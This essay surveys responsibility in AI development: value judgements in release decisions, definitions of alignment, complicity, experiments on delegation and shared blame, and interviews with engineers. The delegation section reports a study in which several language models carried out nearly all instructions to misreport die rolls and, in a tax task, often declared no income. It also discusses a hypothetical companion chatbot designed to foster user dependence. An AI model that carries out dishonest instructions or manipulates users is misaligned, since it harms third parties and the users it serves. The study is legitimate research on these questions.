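Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that verdicts depend on values and concluded that scientists should stop giving them. A scientist might test a batch of polio vaccine for live virus when a doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist applied the strictest standard to everything, the vet would throw away vaccine that he should have used. Jeffrey thought that the scientist should report the probability that the vaccine is safe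 and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

The same method applies to releasing a model. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, and suppose a needless delay does one unit of harm and a wrongful release does *L* units. The expected harm is then 1 − *p* for delaying and *pL* for releasing.

| Decision | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is safe | Expected cost |
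|---|---|---|---|
| Release | *L* | 0 | *pL* |
| Hold | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |

The company should hold the model when *pL* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(*L* + 1). If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, it should hold the model whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If a wrongful release is only 5 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

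Suppose the testers put the chance at 10 per cent. An executive who uses the ratio of 50 expects a release to cost 5 units and a delay to cost 0.9, so she holds the model. An executive who uses the ratio of 5 expects a release to cost 0.5 units and a delay to cost 0.9, so he releases it. They have read the same report and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. (A real company would have more options, such as a release to a few customers, but the costs would matter in the same way.)

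This example supports Jeffrey. A tester who writes "safe" has in effect chosen the ratio of 5, perhaps without noticing. Writing "10 per cent" instead would leave the choice to the person with the authority to make it.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a 10 per cent chance accepts the hypothesis that the chance is 10 per cent, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that figure is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he conceded that the difficulties might be fatal. He also noted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

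### Values in the evidence

Rudner and Jeffrey argued mainly about the scientist's conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that scientists risk error much earlier, when they choose a method, classify what they see and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats dioxin for two years, with 50 females at each dose, and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours.

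A pathologist reviewed the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists also disagreed with each other, so they voted on the slides, and the article about their work described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine later relaxed its limits on dioxin in water based on the 1990 reading.

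Pathologists who treat every doubtful slide as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, while treating every one as a tumour may impose needless costs on industry. One remedy, which Douglas approves of where it works, is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats.

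AI testers face similar doubtful cases. Suppose they reached their figure of 10 per cent by looking up 100 earlier systems with similar test results. Five had clearly done serious harm, 80 had not, and experts disagreed about the other 15. The testers counted a third of the disputed systems as harmful. Counting none of them would have given 5 per cent, and counting all of them 20 per cent. An executive who holds back models above 17 per cent would release this one at 5 per cent and hold it back at 20, so the people who sorted the disputed systems would have made the decision for him. An executive who holds back models above 2 per cent would hold it back either way.

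Jeffrey's supporters can reply that the testers should report the whole range, from 5 to 20 per cent. Gregor Betz argued more generally in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly any doubt remains about them. This is often best, and here it would warn the executive that the answer depends on the disputed cases. But a real test involves dozens of such choices, and the testers may not know how much each one affects the result. Douglas mentions studies that rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows how often they are wrong. She adds that even an estimate of the uncertainty could be mistaken, so the scientist has to judge whether it is good enough.

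Other philosophers defend a narrower kind of neutrality. Isaac Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding what to do, and held that scientists need to weigh practical harms only when deciding what to do. That may excuse a cosmologist from weighing them, but it hardly excuses a tester whose report exists so that an executive can act on it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy-makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. If a company's forms allow only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, a tester who believes the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent must decide which word would mislead the executive least.

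According to *Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022), the ideal of value-free science combines the claim that scientists should avoid value judgements with the claim that they can. The first claim depends on the second, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Even if testers cannot keep values out entirely, they may still have good reason to keep out those they can and to tell the executive about the rest.

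Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may never take the place of evidence. For example, a tester who dislikes companion chatbots must not record a harmless answer as harmful because she wants the product to fail.

An ethics overseer could make these judgements instead of the testers, but Douglas objects that the overseer would need authority at every stage of the work. She adds that scientists would probably resent the overseer and think less about consequences themselves, which would leave the overseer unaware of some of the most important ones. It would be simpler for the executive to state before testing how much worse a wrongful release would be than a needless delay. The testers would use that ratio to settle doubtful cases, and they would record each case so that the executive could ask them to settle it differently. This would leave the choice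 of ends to the executive but require the testers to know what those ends were.

### Intentions and values in AI alignment

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, have a similar disagreement. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls a system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is aligned in this sense, since its mistake is about the facts. Christiano deliberately made the definition narrow. Researchers can work on making a system try to help without first agreeing on what is good. They will need to learn how to do this anyway, because nobody can give good purposes to a system that ignores everyone's intentions.

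The definition leaves open who the operator should be. If the executives count as the operator of the companion chatbot and really want more users to return each week, a chatbot that tries to bring users back is aligned with them, even if it is bad for the users. Christiano could accept this, since he was not trying to say what people ought to want. But an engineer who reports that the chatbot is "aligned" should say whom it is aligned with.

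Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that researchers cannot fully separate the technical part of the problem from the moral part. A system might follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and these can conflict. For example, someone may ask a chatbot to keep him company all night when sleep would be better for him. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system to gain the highest total reward. This suits moral theories that add up good and bad results better than it suits theories that hold some acts wrong whatever their results. So an engineer's choice of training method may limit which values anyone can build in later.

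Engineers can reduce this effect, for example by adding rules that no reward can outweigh. Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, so his argument does not imply that engineers should choose the values either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. A companion chatbot would then have to be a good companion, whatever its owner's weekly target. Engineers would have a more definite goal than "good values", though someone would still have to decide who negotiates.

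### Complicity in bad ends

An engineer who objects to a system's purpose but keeps working on it after losing the argument may share responsibility for what others do with her work. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are answerable for it even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would have burned without any one crew, but each airman intentionally took part in the joint attack.

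This is a better answer to the engineer who says that she is replaceable than any estimate of how much her refusal would set back the work. But the cook in the company canteen also means to do his part, and he is surely less to blame than the engineer who designs the reward. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), judge a helper's blame by how bad the wrong is, how freely she acted, how much she knew about what she was contributing to, how much her help contributed, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The cook contributes almost nothing to the chatbot's effect on its users, while the engineer contributes a great deal. She may still be less to blame than the executive if she objected to the target and he insisted on it.

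Lepora and Goodin also think that it can be right, on balance, to be complicit. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies worked in refugee camps where some of the killers had taken control and were diverting supplies. Agencies that left stopped helping to feed the killers, but they also withdrew care from innocent people. An agency could reasonably stay, but it still had a duty to reduce the help it gave the killers.

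An engineer's duty therefore depends on the harm and on her part in it. If her employer asks her to falsify a safety test, she should refuse, because the deception would be her own act and other people would rely on the result. The weekly target for the chatbot is less clear. Its harm is uncertain and some users may benefit, so she could reasonably object in writing, propose a better measure of success and then carry on with the work, as Weber's official would.

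Rogaway goes further, holding that scientists and engineers must try to promote the social good as well as avoid doing harm. For her, that might mean spending part of her time finding out which users the chatbot hurts. If she stays mainly because she expects to make the product safer, she should decide in advance what she hopes to change and by when. Otherwise she could keep giving herself the same reason for years while the target stayed the same.

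## Experiments on delegation and shared blame

Experiments can show how people behave when they share a task, a question that arguments about what an engineer or an executive ought to do leave open. Experimenters pay volunteers to make small moral choices and vary one thing at a time, such as who gives the order or how many people decide, so any difference in behaviour has a fairly clear cause. The cause is hard to establish inside a company, where executives and engineers also differ in pay, knowledge and temperament.

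### Choosing a goal and leaving the rest to others

People often delegate because someone else has more skill or time. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested whether people also delegate to avoid making a selfish choice themselves. In three experiments, volunteers repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, describe the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is just carrying out orders.

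An agent who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be mean even if nobody asks him to be. An executive could get a similar result by promoting the product teams whose numbers rise, without discussing how the teams raised them.

Delegation doesn't always make people less generous. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), volunteers chose whether to divide some money themselves or let an agent do it. (Economists call the player who divides the money the "dictator.") Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. Perhaps the most selfish people wanted to control the money themselves. If so, the effect of delegation depends on who chooses to delegate and how they pick their agents.

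For *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) recruited 597 Americans online, showed each of them ten die rolls, and paid them one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to do it. In a second study with 801 people, delegation was optional and about half chose it. The results for those who delegated were nearly the same as in the first study.

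| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes the rules must state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two, while someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to say which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial lets people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. Honesty also fell when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so delegation seems to have some effect even when the instructions are completely clear.

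The 15 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of setting a goal. The dial had seven positions, and the researchers counted only the one at the accurate end as honest. A participant who picked a position at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. If the steps were even, a participant one position away from full accuracy gained only about four cents by cheating. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the totals participants asked for, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held. Changing the labels on the dial also made little difference.

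The executives of the imaginary companion chatbot asked for 50 per cent of users to return each week, which is an instruction much like a setting on the dial. They never told anyone to make the chatbot sound hurt when users said goodnight. But the participants in the experiment could see that moving the dial towards profit meant giving up accuracy, whereas a weekly target doesn't show what the company will give up to reach it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about executives who suspect what their target will lead to than about those who have no idea.

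### Subordinates who go along

A vague or dishonest instruction does less harm if the person who receives it refuses to follow it. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write separate instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and a language model. Participants reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from people.

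The researchers then paid 975 other people to act as agents and rewarded them for following the instructions. These human agents carried out roughly 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent.

A fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they paid a 35 per cent tax to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, machine agents declared no income in 61 per cent of reports and human agents in 26 per cent. Both declared the full income 35 per cent of the time, but 39 per cent of human agents declared part of it, which machines rarely did. Many people apparently compromised when they disliked an order, as an engineer might by weakening a harmful reward without removing it.

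A company that gives an engineer's work to an AI agent may lose this kind of resistance, though written prohibitions can partly replace it. The most effective prohibition in the die-roll study stated that the model was not permitted to misreport the rolls, and it appeared at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well, which is a problem because a company cannot foresee every task that needs a specific prohibition. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

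The best-known research on subordinates dates from 1961 and 1962, when the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were taking part in a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, to a "learner", who was in fact an actor. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results.

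| Version | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant gives the shocks | 25 of 40 |
| Participant gives the shocks while two colleagues urge him on | 29 of 40 |
| Participant reads out the questions while a colleague gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Participant gives the shocks, but two colleagues refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses how strong the shocks are | 1 of 40 |

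When participants only read out the questions and someone else operated the switch, nearly all of them continued to the end. Their part was still necessary to the procedure. Many technical staff are in a similar position, since an engineer who cleans the data for a harmful product never meets the people it harms.

Part of the increase may have come from the colleague's example rather than the lesser role, because watching someone else give every shock shows the participant that an ordinary person is willing to do it. The version in which two colleagues urged the participant on is therefore a useful comparison, and the difference between its 29 and 37 is smaller than the one between 25 and 37. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that an indirect role made obedience more likely. But only one version had such a role, so their analysis could not separate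 the role's effect from that of anything else unique to that version.

The version in which participants chose the strength of the shocks bears most directly on the division between ends and means. Only one person in 40 went to the maximum, although most participants did so when the experimenter told them to. People may therefore carry out a purpose they would hardly ever have chosen, so a company cannot infer that its engineers approve of a goal just because they work towards it. Seeing two colleagues refuse affected participants even more than physical distance from the switch did, which suggests that an engineer's open objection may free others to object.

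Milgram explained his results by arguing that people give up their sense of responsibility when they follow an authority's instructions. Later researchers have found evidence against this. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter in an open textbook, reports that many participants tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers, which people who had given up their sense of responsibility would not have done. Jarrett's *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (2017) describes "engaged followership" as the leading theory today. On this view, participants did something they would normally think wrong because they believed it served science.

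The explanations suggest different remedies. If subordinates stop feeling responsible, reminding them that they are may help. A reminder will do little for engineers who already feel responsible and believe the company's mission justifies the product. They would need evidence that the product does not serve the mission. Jarrett's title also points to a problem for both explanations, since people who suspected that nobody was in danger had less reason to refuse. This matters for the numbers in the table, but it does not obviously explain why they varied so much between versions.

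### Groups in which no one is decisive

An engineer who thinks someone else would do the work if she refused believes that refusing would change nothing. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how much this belief matters. Each of 124 volunteers in Bonn, mostly students, chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. If a volunteer took the money, the experimenters had the mouse gassed, and all the volunteers had already seen a video of the process. A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, but the volunteers learned this only afterwards. Of the volunteers, 46.0 per cent took the money.

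Another 128 volunteers made the same choice in groups of eight and could not consult one another. Each still received €10 for choosing the money, but if even one member took it, all eight mice died. This time 58.6 per cent took it, and every group lost all its mice. If groups had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so this result alone is fairly weak evidence. But Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer.

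A volunteer who cares only about results has less reason to refuse the money in a group than alone, because in a group her refusal saves the mice only if all seven other members also refuse. Let *p* be the chance that they do, and let *v* be what saving the mice is worth to her in euros. She should refuse only when *pv* > 10. If she decides alone, *p* is 1, so she will refuse if she values the mice at more than €10. If she is in a group and thinks *p* is 10 per cent, she must value them at more than €100 to refuse.

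The true chance was far lower. Since 41.4 per cent of volunteers refused, the chance that seven others would all refuse was 0.414⁷, or about 0.2 per cent. At that chance, she would have to value the mice at more than €4,800. But half the volunteers put the chance above 10 per cent, and those who thought their choice more likely to matter were much more likely to refuse. If they had known more about what the others would do, more of them would probably have taken the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 14 per cent would have refused whatever they expected the others to do.

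The charity experiment supports this prediction about information. When volunteers repeated it, those who decided alone donated about as often as before, but those in groups became more selfish. In another version, group members chose in turn, and those who learned that somebody had already taken the money almost never gave it up.

The mouse experiment resembles competition between AI companies, where one company's release can be enough to cause a harm that the others would have avoided. A release board is different if each member can veto the release, because any one of them can prevent the harm. But members may be tempted to leave the objection to someone else, much as in the bystander effect, in which people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. A company can reduce this temptation by asking each member for a written decision before anyone sees the others'.

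### Who gets the blame

People may also delegate because they expect others to blame them less. To test this, Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could instead pass this choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Each point was worth three Swiss francs, then about $2.40.

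One of the two receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom the receivers held responsible. The average deductions after an unfair division were as follows.

| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
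| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first player avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating to another person. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. Two in five second players chose the unfair division, so the first player earned an average of 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or 5.93 points, by delegating. A first player who decided in person could expect 4.73 points from the unfair division and 4.80 from the fair one.

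The first players seemed to understand that delegating would shift punishment to the second player. Only 17 per cent of them delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56 per cent when receivers could. Another 96 students played ten rounds with new partners each time. Even with experience, receivers kept punishing mainly the second player, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

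Delegating to a die protected the first player less, though it still helped. This is some evidence about how people divide blame between a device and its user. But a die has no developer for the receivers to blame, and nobody thinks it understands what it is doing. The deductions in this experiment don't show whether people would treat an AI system more like the second player or transfer some of the user's blame to the company that built it.

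The receivers were also the victims, and an outsider might judge differently. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which an uninvolved observer could punish. One player could divide $10 with a recipient directly, or take money from an intermediary, who was then supposed to share what was left. If the player took all $10, the intermediary had nothing to share. Observers still punished that player less than one who kept all $10 in a direct division, although the recipient got nothing in both cases. So delegation can reduce blame even when the delegate has no real power.

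Bartling and Fischbacher propose a simple measure of responsibility to explain the deductions. It divides responsibility for a bad outcome in proportion to how much each person's action raised an observer's estimate of the probability of that outcome. Suppose the first player may only choose fairly or delegate, and an observer expects 62 per cent of first players to delegate and 39 per cent of second players to choose unfairly. Before anyone acts, the probability of an unfair division is 0.62 × 0.39, or about 24 per cent. Delegating raises it to 39 per cent, an increase of 15 percentage points, and the second player's unfair choice raises it to 100 per cent, an increase of 61 points. The first player's share of responsibility is therefore 15/76, or about 20 per cent.

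This measure accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in deductions, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29 per cent for one based on the players' intentions. But it underestimated the blame delegators received. In the version where the first player could not choose unfairly in person, the receivers took 1.53 points from the first player and 2.85 from the second, so the first player's share of the deductions was 35 per cent rather than 20.

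The measure assigns less responsibility to a subordinate who has little freedom. Suppose an observer of the companion chatbot first puts the chance of widespread dependence at 10 per cent. The executive's target raises that estimate to 90 per cent, because engineers usually build what they are told to build, and the engineers' work then raises it to 100. The executive accounts for 80 of the 90 points of increase, and so bears about 89 per cent of the responsibility. The second players in Zurich were free to choose fairly, so that experiment doesn't show that the public will always blame the engineer.

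Bartling and Fischbacher's measure is better at predicting whom people will punish than at guiding whom they should punish. Used as a moral rule, it has the odd result that an engineer known to obey every order gets less blame for carrying one out than an engineer who often refuses, because her obedience surprises nobody. Braham and van Hees would instead ask whether she had a reasonable alternative.

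### From volunteers to AI staff

None of these experiments recruited people who build or release AI systems. The participants were students and online volunteers, who had no professional code, no reputation in a field and no colleagues they would see the next day. A safety tester may refuse an order that a volunteer would follow, because she sees refusing such orders as part of her job. But she may also have spent years learning to trust the people who give the orders, which could make her more likely to comply.

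The stakes are hard to compare. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die roll. Some people who would lie for that amount might not risk hurting a user for a bonus, but an executive may have a fortune in company shares at stake. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport. This makes it less likely that volunteers treated the task as a game, but dodging a fare is still more like misreporting a die roll than approving a model.

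The risk to their careers probably makes subordinates more obedient than the experiments suggest. A volunteer who refused to cheat lost only a small payment, whereas an engineer who refuses may lose her salary, her unvested shares and sometimes her right to live in the country. But engineers can do things that the experimenters ruled out, such as asking the executive what a target is for, finding out how many colleagues share their concerns, or proposing a different product. The mouse experiment would have been very different if the eight members of each group could have talked and made a binding agreement.

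The harm was also much clearer in the laboratory, where participants knew that a mouse would die or that a receiver would get one point instead of five. Staff at an AI company may honestly disagree about whether a harm will happen. This uncertainty makes it easier for them to excuse their actions, though some of those excuses are true.

Repeating a decision seems unlikely to solve the problem by itself, since groups became more selfish with repetition in the charity experiment and delegation became more common in Zurich. The volunteers in Zurich changed partners every round, so nobody could build up a reputation for passing unpleasant decisions to others. Real companies could differ if people investigated each failure and the same executives had to answer for it every time.

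An experiment on AI staff would not be hard to design. Researchers could give release managers at several companies the same fictional test results, ask half to make the decision themselves and half to set a target for a team, and compare how much risk each group accepted. The researchers could then ask engineers to carry out the resulting instructions. The managers would know that no product was at stake, but they would still bring the habits and loyalties of their profession to the choice.

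## Interviews and surveys of engineers

Researchers have also asked people who build AI systems where their responsibility ends. Interviews cannot isolate causes as experiments can, but the people interviewed have real employers, deadlines and customers. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people with AI expertise across North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers, and seven contributors to open-source projects. Their jobs ranged from machine-learning engineer to project manager, and all but one were men.

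The interviewees readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but they nearly always thought preventing it was somebody else's job, usually somebody outside their own team.

### Software in separate parts

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building large programs from self-contained parts. Each part hides its inner workings, so an engineer can use it without understanding it. Suppose a power station's operators want cameras that detect people at its fence. A university group may publish the method, volunteers may turn it into free software that includes a trained model, and a contractor may then train that model further on pictures from the station's cameras, all without meeting one another.

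Programmers have built software in separate parts since the 1970s. This lets specialists do what they are good at, and a team can often repair one part without touching the rest, although studies of these benefits have had mixed results. It becomes a problem when engineers think they can hand over responsibility along with the code. Because they do not need to know how the next part works, they may come to think they can ignore its purpose too.

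The way companies assign work encourages this. One interviewee said nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI, so he had no time for it in a normal week. At another company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he himself might have more to contribute. Some teams left contractors to write their model cards, short documents describing a model's uses and limits. Engineers on those teams wanted to build features for customers and saw the cards as paperwork to finish before a release.

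### The top, middle and bottom of a supply chain

Widder and Nafus compare people at different distances from the final user. Far from the user, a university researcher had developed a general procedure for improving machine-learning models. He liked that its uses were potentially endless, and the only abuses he could think of were ones common to all machine learning. One person at this distance placed himself a step further back than the gunmaker in the usual argument that tools are neutral. He compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels, and he did not know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun."

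He had a point, since someone who sells pipe-making machines cannot inspect every pipe. But people who make general tools can still make some uses harder. Another interviewee's team, which supplied software for detecting whether a picture contained a face, removed the parts that would have made it easy to identify whose face it was. A determined customer could still have built a recognition system, but with more work. Braham and van Hees would ask only whether the team had a reasonable alternative that made the harm less likely, and it did.

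An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine translation demos from parts other people had written. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, because it belonged to an open-source project. He also did not check the translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know about it, and he thought the client who deployed the system had final responsibility. But he had chosen which parts to use, and his company's logo would appear on the result. Widder and Nafus thought he was sincere; he had begun by apologising that his project was too simple to help with research on ethics.

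A technical lead who worked on virtual-reality software for defence companies could describe possible harms in detail. He worried that someone might alter the software to encourage a user's suicide, and he distrusted Facebook, which supplied the headsets. He also knew that his company chose its customers carefully. But he was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He thought he should not be in conversations with customers at all.

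The interviewees believed that people have more control over a system's effects when its possible uses are narrower. If they acted on that belief, most of the responsibility would fall to people at the bottom of the chain, but the technical lead at that level passed it to colleagues in his own company. Widder and Nafus chose these three speakers to illustrate a pattern, so their cases do not show how common each attitude is at each level.

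Passing on responsibility for a harm makes sense only if the next person can do something about it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that the next person always can. When a company trains an existing model further on its own data, the training changes the model, and nobody can easily tell what the original model and the new data each contributed to the result. If the original developer made the model meet a particular standard of fairness, later developers face different trade-offs between fairness and performance. Later developers also cannot reverse some of the early choices.

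Knowledge also gets lost as it passes between companies. Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool whose maker must explain each recommendation but relies on other companies' software to read the applications. The maker has to base its explanation on the ones those companies provide, and the result becomes less accurate as the chain of suppliers grows longer and wider. So the engineer who made the translation demonstrations may have been wrong to leave bias to the next person, even if that person knows a great deal about bias.

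Hopkins and colleagues do not think companies should stop specialising. Specialising reduces costs, and they regard it as a sign that the industry is maturing. They report that companies began to rely much more on other firms' models after 2022, when powerful general-purpose models became widely available. Widder and Nafus had finished their interviews by then, so more engineers probably work in the middle of a chain now than did then.

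### Blaming users, clients and data

In earlier interviews, engineers had passed responsibility to the user. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies whose products included software for hospitals, factories and vehicles. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but that their development practices did not take ethics into account.

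The respondents did document their decisions, test their models and worry about unpredictable behaviour, although they did not call this ethics. The one who worked on a medical system had removed some functions to make it more predictable. They thought about harm mainly as physical injury and largely ignored effects on people's feelings or on society. A team that thinks this way would be unlikely to notice users becoming emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot.

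Most respondents had tried to prevent harm, but they left the main responsibility to the user, such as a doctor who reads the system's suggestion and decides what to do. They also thought that users would gain nothing from the technical details. One said that workers in a paper mill did not know what happened inside the system and did not need to. These views are partly compatible. A doctor can use a blood test without understanding the chemistry, but she needs to know when the test tends to be wrong. Another respondent wondered how to tell users that his system's information was uncertain, and admitted that he had not really spoken to them.

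The medical developer said his team thought about ethics even less than it otherwise would because strict rules already covered matters such as data management. Vakkuri and colleagues, however, conclude that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. Both may be true, since a rule can make a team deal with the harms it lists while giving the team less reason to look for others.

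Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia and give a more sympathetic account of engineers. The interviewees saw themselves as mediators who had the expertise while others made the decisions. In their view, powerful organisations set the terms of the work, users did what they liked with the product, and the systems could develop in ways that their makers did not control. Orr and Davis conclude that AI ethics cannot be the job of any single party, and that groups need guidance and oversight at every stage. This is fair to the engineers, but it doesn't tell individual engineers what to do. As mediators, they could at least tell the client what the brief has left out.

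These two studies describe the industry before it had released a popular chatbot, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The newest interview study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), is only partly more recent, because it draws on 30 interviews with AI professionals from 2021 and 27 from 2023. Some people were interviewed twice, so the 57 interviews cover 44 people, many of them managers, data scientists or researchers.

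These professionals most often blamed the data for the harms AI was doing to society. One said that a computer could only be as biased as the data people put into it. But technical staff usually choose the data, so this explanation should implicate the people who give it. Another interviewee recognized this and said that developers who blamed the data were closing their eyes. A third did not hold any specific group responsible, but she said that only the developers who understood the data were able to remove the bias.

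Anthis and colleagues also asked about trade-offs between goals, such as making a system fair and making its predictions accurate. Some interviewees denied that any trade-off existed. One argued that nobody would buy an untrustworthy model, so doing the right thing and making money could not conflict. Those who accepted trade-offs consistently said that other people or institutions should make them. A senior specialist in AI policy saw his role as giving information to the people who would choose, and assured them, "We will not be holding either choice against you."

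That may be a proper attitude for an adviser. Jeffrey likewise wanted scientists to leave decisions to others, but he assumed that someone would make them. If the engineer expects a policy specialist to make the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the specialist expects the engineer's client to make it, the system will still have some balance between the two, set by whoever trained the model.

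### From a business goal to a target

Technical staff also help choose a system's goals without noticing. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the team's projects involved a business that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had a poor or short credit history. The business goal was to improve the quality of these sales leads.

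The team first had to decide what made one lead better than another. One possible definition of a good lead was a person whom a dealer would agree to finance. But dealers differed in whom they accepted, and the team lacked the data it needed about their decisions. So it used credit scores instead, and the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

Each step was reasonable, but together they changed whom the model would favour. Suppose 1,000 people apply, with these invented figures.

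| Credit score | Applicants | Applicants whom some dealer would finance |
|---|---|---|
| Above 500 | 400 | 240 |
| 500 or below | 600 | 180 |

A model that perfectly predicted the dealers' decisions would select 420 people. A model that perfectly predicted credit scores would select 400, including 160 whom every dealer would refuse. It would also reject 180 people whom some dealer would have financed, 43 per cent of those who could have got a loan. Both models would score 100 per cent on an accuracy test, because the test compares each model only with its own target. Neither target takes account of whether the buyer could afford the car.

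The managers could say that they had asked for better leads and that the data scientists had picked the target. The data scientists could reply that the available data left them little choice. Passi and Barocas found that business and technical staff negotiate such targets but rarely discuss them as moral questions. They argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on how people formulate the problem as on the final model.

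This was one team in one company. At another company, a manager with strong views could dictate the target. But the people who know which data exist will always have some influence on the choice, so an engineer who says she only optimises the target should be asked who proposed it. The team could help its managers by recording which targets it rejected and who would have benefited from each.

### Concerned engineers with little power

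Some of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed did act on their concerns. A possible client asked one engineer's team to build what it called object tracking. In the videos, she saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the software would record them as doing nothing when they took a break. Nobody on her team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. Delaying a project this way avoids a confrontation, but an employer who never hears the reason may accept the next such client, and a colleague who has not seen the videos may not object.

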